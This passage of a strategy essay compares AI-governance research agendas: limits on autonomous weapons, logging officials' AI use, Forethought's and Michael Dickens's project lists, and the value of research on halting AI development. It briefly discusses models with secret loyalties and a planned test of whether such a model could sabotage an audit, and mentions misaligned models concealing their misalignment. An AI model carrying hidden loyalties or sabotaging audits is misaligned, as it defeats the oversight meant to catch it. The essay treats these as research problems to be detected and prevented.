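Another safeguard is to limit how much autonomous force one person can command. Engineers could require several people to approve an attack, or build weapons that don't work inside the country's own borders. In the United States, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the government could withdraw it at any time. Forethought wants Congress to write such limits into law, perhaps through the military and intelligence bills it must pass every year.

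Someone also has to notice when officials abuse AI. AI companies often can't, because government contracts may forbid them to keep records of how officials use their systems. Forethought suggests that agencies log their own use of AI, and that software report suspicious activity to a congressional committee or a special court. Researchers would then need to find out how overseers could check secret military work without exposing it.

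Addressing secret loyalties requires more technical work. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend recording where training data came from, testing how models behave and searching their weights for malicious patterns. They also want AI companies and security agencies to share information about attacks. Auditors may use AI systems to do some of these checks, and those systems could have secret loyalties too. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* therefore includes a test of whether a secretly loyal model could sabotage an audit.

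Halting AI development requires governments to monitor developers, while preventing a coup requires others to monitor the government. Both goals depend on who controls the Off Switch, Barnett and Scher's term for the infrastructure needed for a halt. Their research questions include how to keep it from people trying to seize power, but someone mainly worried about coups would want an answer before anyone built it.

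### One plan for several goals

The Windfall Clause is a 2020 proposal that AI companies promise to share part of their profits if those profits become extraordinarily large. It could reduce inequality by spreading the gains from AI, and could weaken the race between companies because the winner would keep less.

These two goals lead to different research. Lawyers who want to reduce inequality need to know who should receive the money and whether a court could make a company pay. The clause would help with this even if only the winner had signed it. Researchers who want to weaken the race need to know how far profit drives it, since a chief executive who wants power or fame might race just as hard. They would also need to find a way to get every leading company to sign, because any that didn't would have as much reason to race as before.

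A plan can serve two goals, but its most useful version may depend on the goal. A funder who cares about inequality could support a clause that one company is ready to sign, while one who cares about racing might wait for a version that all the leading companies would accept.

### Two lists of projects

Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* describes eight projects, roughly in order of how excited the authors are about them:

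1. An organisation that evaluates the character of AI systems, such as their honesty and when they refuse requests
2. AI that can do research on large strategic questions
3. An organisation that checks models for sabotage and hidden instructions
4. A broker for deals that reward misaligned AI systems for admitting it
5. Tools that make public debate more honest, such as records of how often pundits are right
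6. Tools that help people negotiate and check agreements
7. An institute for space governance
8. A coalition of AI researchers who would act together if companies crossed agreed lines

Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, wrote the other list for Rethink Priorities, and announced it in Philosophical Multicore's *AI Safety Landscape & Strategic Gaps* (2025). He recommends four projects, in no particular order:

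- Talking to policymakers about the risk that AI causes human extinction
- Drafting laws to reduce that risk
- Persuading AI companies to train models to care about animals
- Finding ways to make the world after transformative AI better for animals

The lists differ partly because their authors want different things. Forethought looks beyond survival to concerns such as the character of AI systems, which could affect almost every part of the future. Dickens mainly wants to prevent extinction, and thinks a moratorium would be the best way to do so. He also includes animal welfare because he sees perhaps a 20% chance that even an aligned AI would treat animals badly, and the problem gets far less than 20% of AI safety funding. This comparison assumes that the problems are about equally important and equally easy to work on, which is hard to know.

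They also disagree about what people can achieve in time. Dickens puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 25% to 75%. He thinks digital minds, coups and other problems beyond alignment are extremely important. But he argues that if advanced AI can help solve them, starting now has little benefit, and if it can't, there is almost no hope of solving them before it arrives.

The dilemma is too strict, since people can improve a decision without solving the whole problem. AI companies are already writing rules for how their models should behave, and a better rule about helping with coups could matter within a year. Dickens makes a similar exception for animals, because he knows of ways to influence how companies train their models. So the disagreement is mostly about which problems people can influence quickly.

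Dickens prefers advocacy to policy research because research already gets much more money. He cites an estimate that there are three times as many governance researchers as advocates. He wrote in 2025, before the year's most prominent campaigns and elections on AI, so advocacy is probably less neglected now. But he thought Congress might become friendlier to regulation after the 2026 elections, which now looks likely.

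Dickens thinks that raising governments' general expertise in AI would probably do harm. Officials who learn how powerful AI is may decide to race for it, and the experts they hire may come from companies that oppose regulation. CFG's evaluators recommended hiring AI experts, but they were asking what would help European governments cope, while Dickens wants governments to become more willing to stop.

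Similar projects can serve different goals. Forethought's coalition would refuse to work for companies or government projects that failed to meet minimal conditions, such as training models not to help with blatant seizures of power. Dickens gives an honourable mention to Toby Ord's idea that leading AI scientists could agree not to build advanced AI at all, modelled on the biologists' moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Scientists who dismiss the danger of extinction could join Forethought's coalition but would probably refuse to join Ord's agreement.

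Neither list gives a complete ranking. Forethought already works on AI character and space governance, and its staff disagree somewhat about the order. Dickens spent only three months on his report and an hour on some topics. He left out technical safety research partly because other people were better placed to judge it. A project's absence from his list is therefore only weak evidence that it isn't worth funding.

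### When more strategy research pays

Dickens suspects that researchers, including himself, overrate research because they enjoy it. In the worked example, strategy research that revealed for certain whether alignment is hard would raise the value of the funder's $1 million from 0.0001 to 0.00013 of the value at stake. The gain comes from choosing halting only when alignment is hard, in which case halting is worth 0.0002.

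If returns are linear, so that half the money does half as much good, it would be worth spending up to about 23% of the budget on the study. The remaining 77% would then do 0.77 × 0.00013 ≈ 0.0001 of good, the same as spending the whole budget on security without a study.

A real study would be less reliable. Suppose it gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not alignment is hard. A finding that alignment is hard would then raise the funder's probability that it is hard from 30% to 63%, just above the 57% needed to choose halting. The average value with the study would be 0.000106, so the study would be worth only about 5% of the budget. If the study were right 70% of the time, the same finding would raise the probability only to 50%. The funder would choose security whatever the result, so the study would be worth nothing.

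Research is also worth less if it finishes after the best opportunities have passed. Some questions may stay unanswered even with more money. Muehlhauser's doubts about how much progress strategy researchers had made are a reason to expect this.

Strategy research is worth more when many people can use it. A study that was right 80% of the time would be worth more than $5 million if it guided $100 million of grants and returns stayed linear. Strategy research is worth less to someone with firm views. If the funder saw a 90% chance that alignment was hard, the halting grant would have an expected value of 0.000177. Certainty would raise this to 0.00019, so even a perfect study would be worth only about 7% of the budget.

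Forethought hopes that AI can make strategy research much cheaper, and thinks that getting this ability even three to six months earlier could matter a great deal. Strategic judgement may lag behind other AI skills because correct answers are hard to produce and good human examples are rare. Forethought suggests paying thoughtful people to rate arguments, so that developers can train and test models on the ratings. It also wants funders to be ready to spend far more than $100 million on running the models. The models could help with questions that need careful reasoning about known facts, but would help less with how superhuman systems will behave, because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

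### How tactics research can change the goal

Research into how to achieve a goal sometimes shows that the goal is harder to reach, or less useful, than its supporters thought. Suppose a second funder thinks there is a 70% chance that alignment is hard, which makes the halting grant worth 0.000131, more than the security grant. If tactics researchers then find that secret projects would halve the effect of a halt when alignment is hard, from 20 percentage points to 10, the halting grant is worth only 0.000061. The funder should switch to security, even though their view of alignment has not changed.

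Koopmanschap and Barten's results could have this effect. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling about threefold a year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 1,100 after two years and 120 after four. Satellites might find such a project now, but it would soon fit in an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined state could hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips even today.

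A discouraging result can also change the plan without changing the goal. People who want a halt might push for it sooner, while secret projects are still large enough to find, or put more effort into restricting the research that lowers computing needs. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Because progress may be easier on the other two tasks, Koopmanschap and Barten don't conclude that research should concentrate on finding hidden chips.

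Scher's work suggests that a halt would need to start before AI systems can do AI research themselves, which OpenAI is aiming for by March 2028. A secret project currently needs both chips and human experts, any of whom might talk. Once AI systems can do the research, a project would need only chips and a capable model, so whistleblowers would be much less useful. One of Scher's suggestions is therefore to keep developers from building models that can do AI research, perhaps by limiting code to 5% of their training data. People who favour a halt could seek that limit first, though the companies would probably fight it hard because writing code is one of the most useful things their models do.

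### Starting before the goal is settled

Funders can pay for some tactics research before they settle on a goal. Suppose a funder is considering a two-year project to build equipment for monitoring data centres. If the project starts now, it will finish by about January 2029, with a 72% chance of being in time on Kokotajlo's forecast. If the funder first spends four years finding out whether a halt is the right goal, the project will finish by about January 2033, and the chance falls to 37%.

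If the funder waits, it pays for the project only if a halt proves to be the right goal. Starting now risks wasting that money but raises the chance of finishing in time from 37% to 72%. Starting now therefore does more good per dollar if the chance that a halt is the right goal is above 0.37 ÷ 0.72, or about 51%. The required chance is lower if the equipment would also help with other goals, such as checking whether rival states are keeping to limits under a sabotage regime.

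Some plans take so little work that they are worth preparing even for an unlikely event. If a government ever runs its own AI project, Forethought expects it to design the project during a crisis and rely on existing plans. Forethought wants someone to write a template now that divides control among several parties, requires outside audits and gives the project an end date. A few lawyers could probably do this in months, and the template would be useful to both opponents and supporters of such a project.

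Early work is riskier when other people could misuse the results. Scher acknowledges that a catalogue of ways to catch violators might help them avoid getting caught, and that governments could use some of the methods for political repression. Whistleblower protection carries little of this risk, and governments could introduce it quickly. Software that lets inspectors monitor researchers' computers is much riskier and needs less of a head start, because many companies already use similar software, so funders who aren't sure they want a halt could leave it until later.
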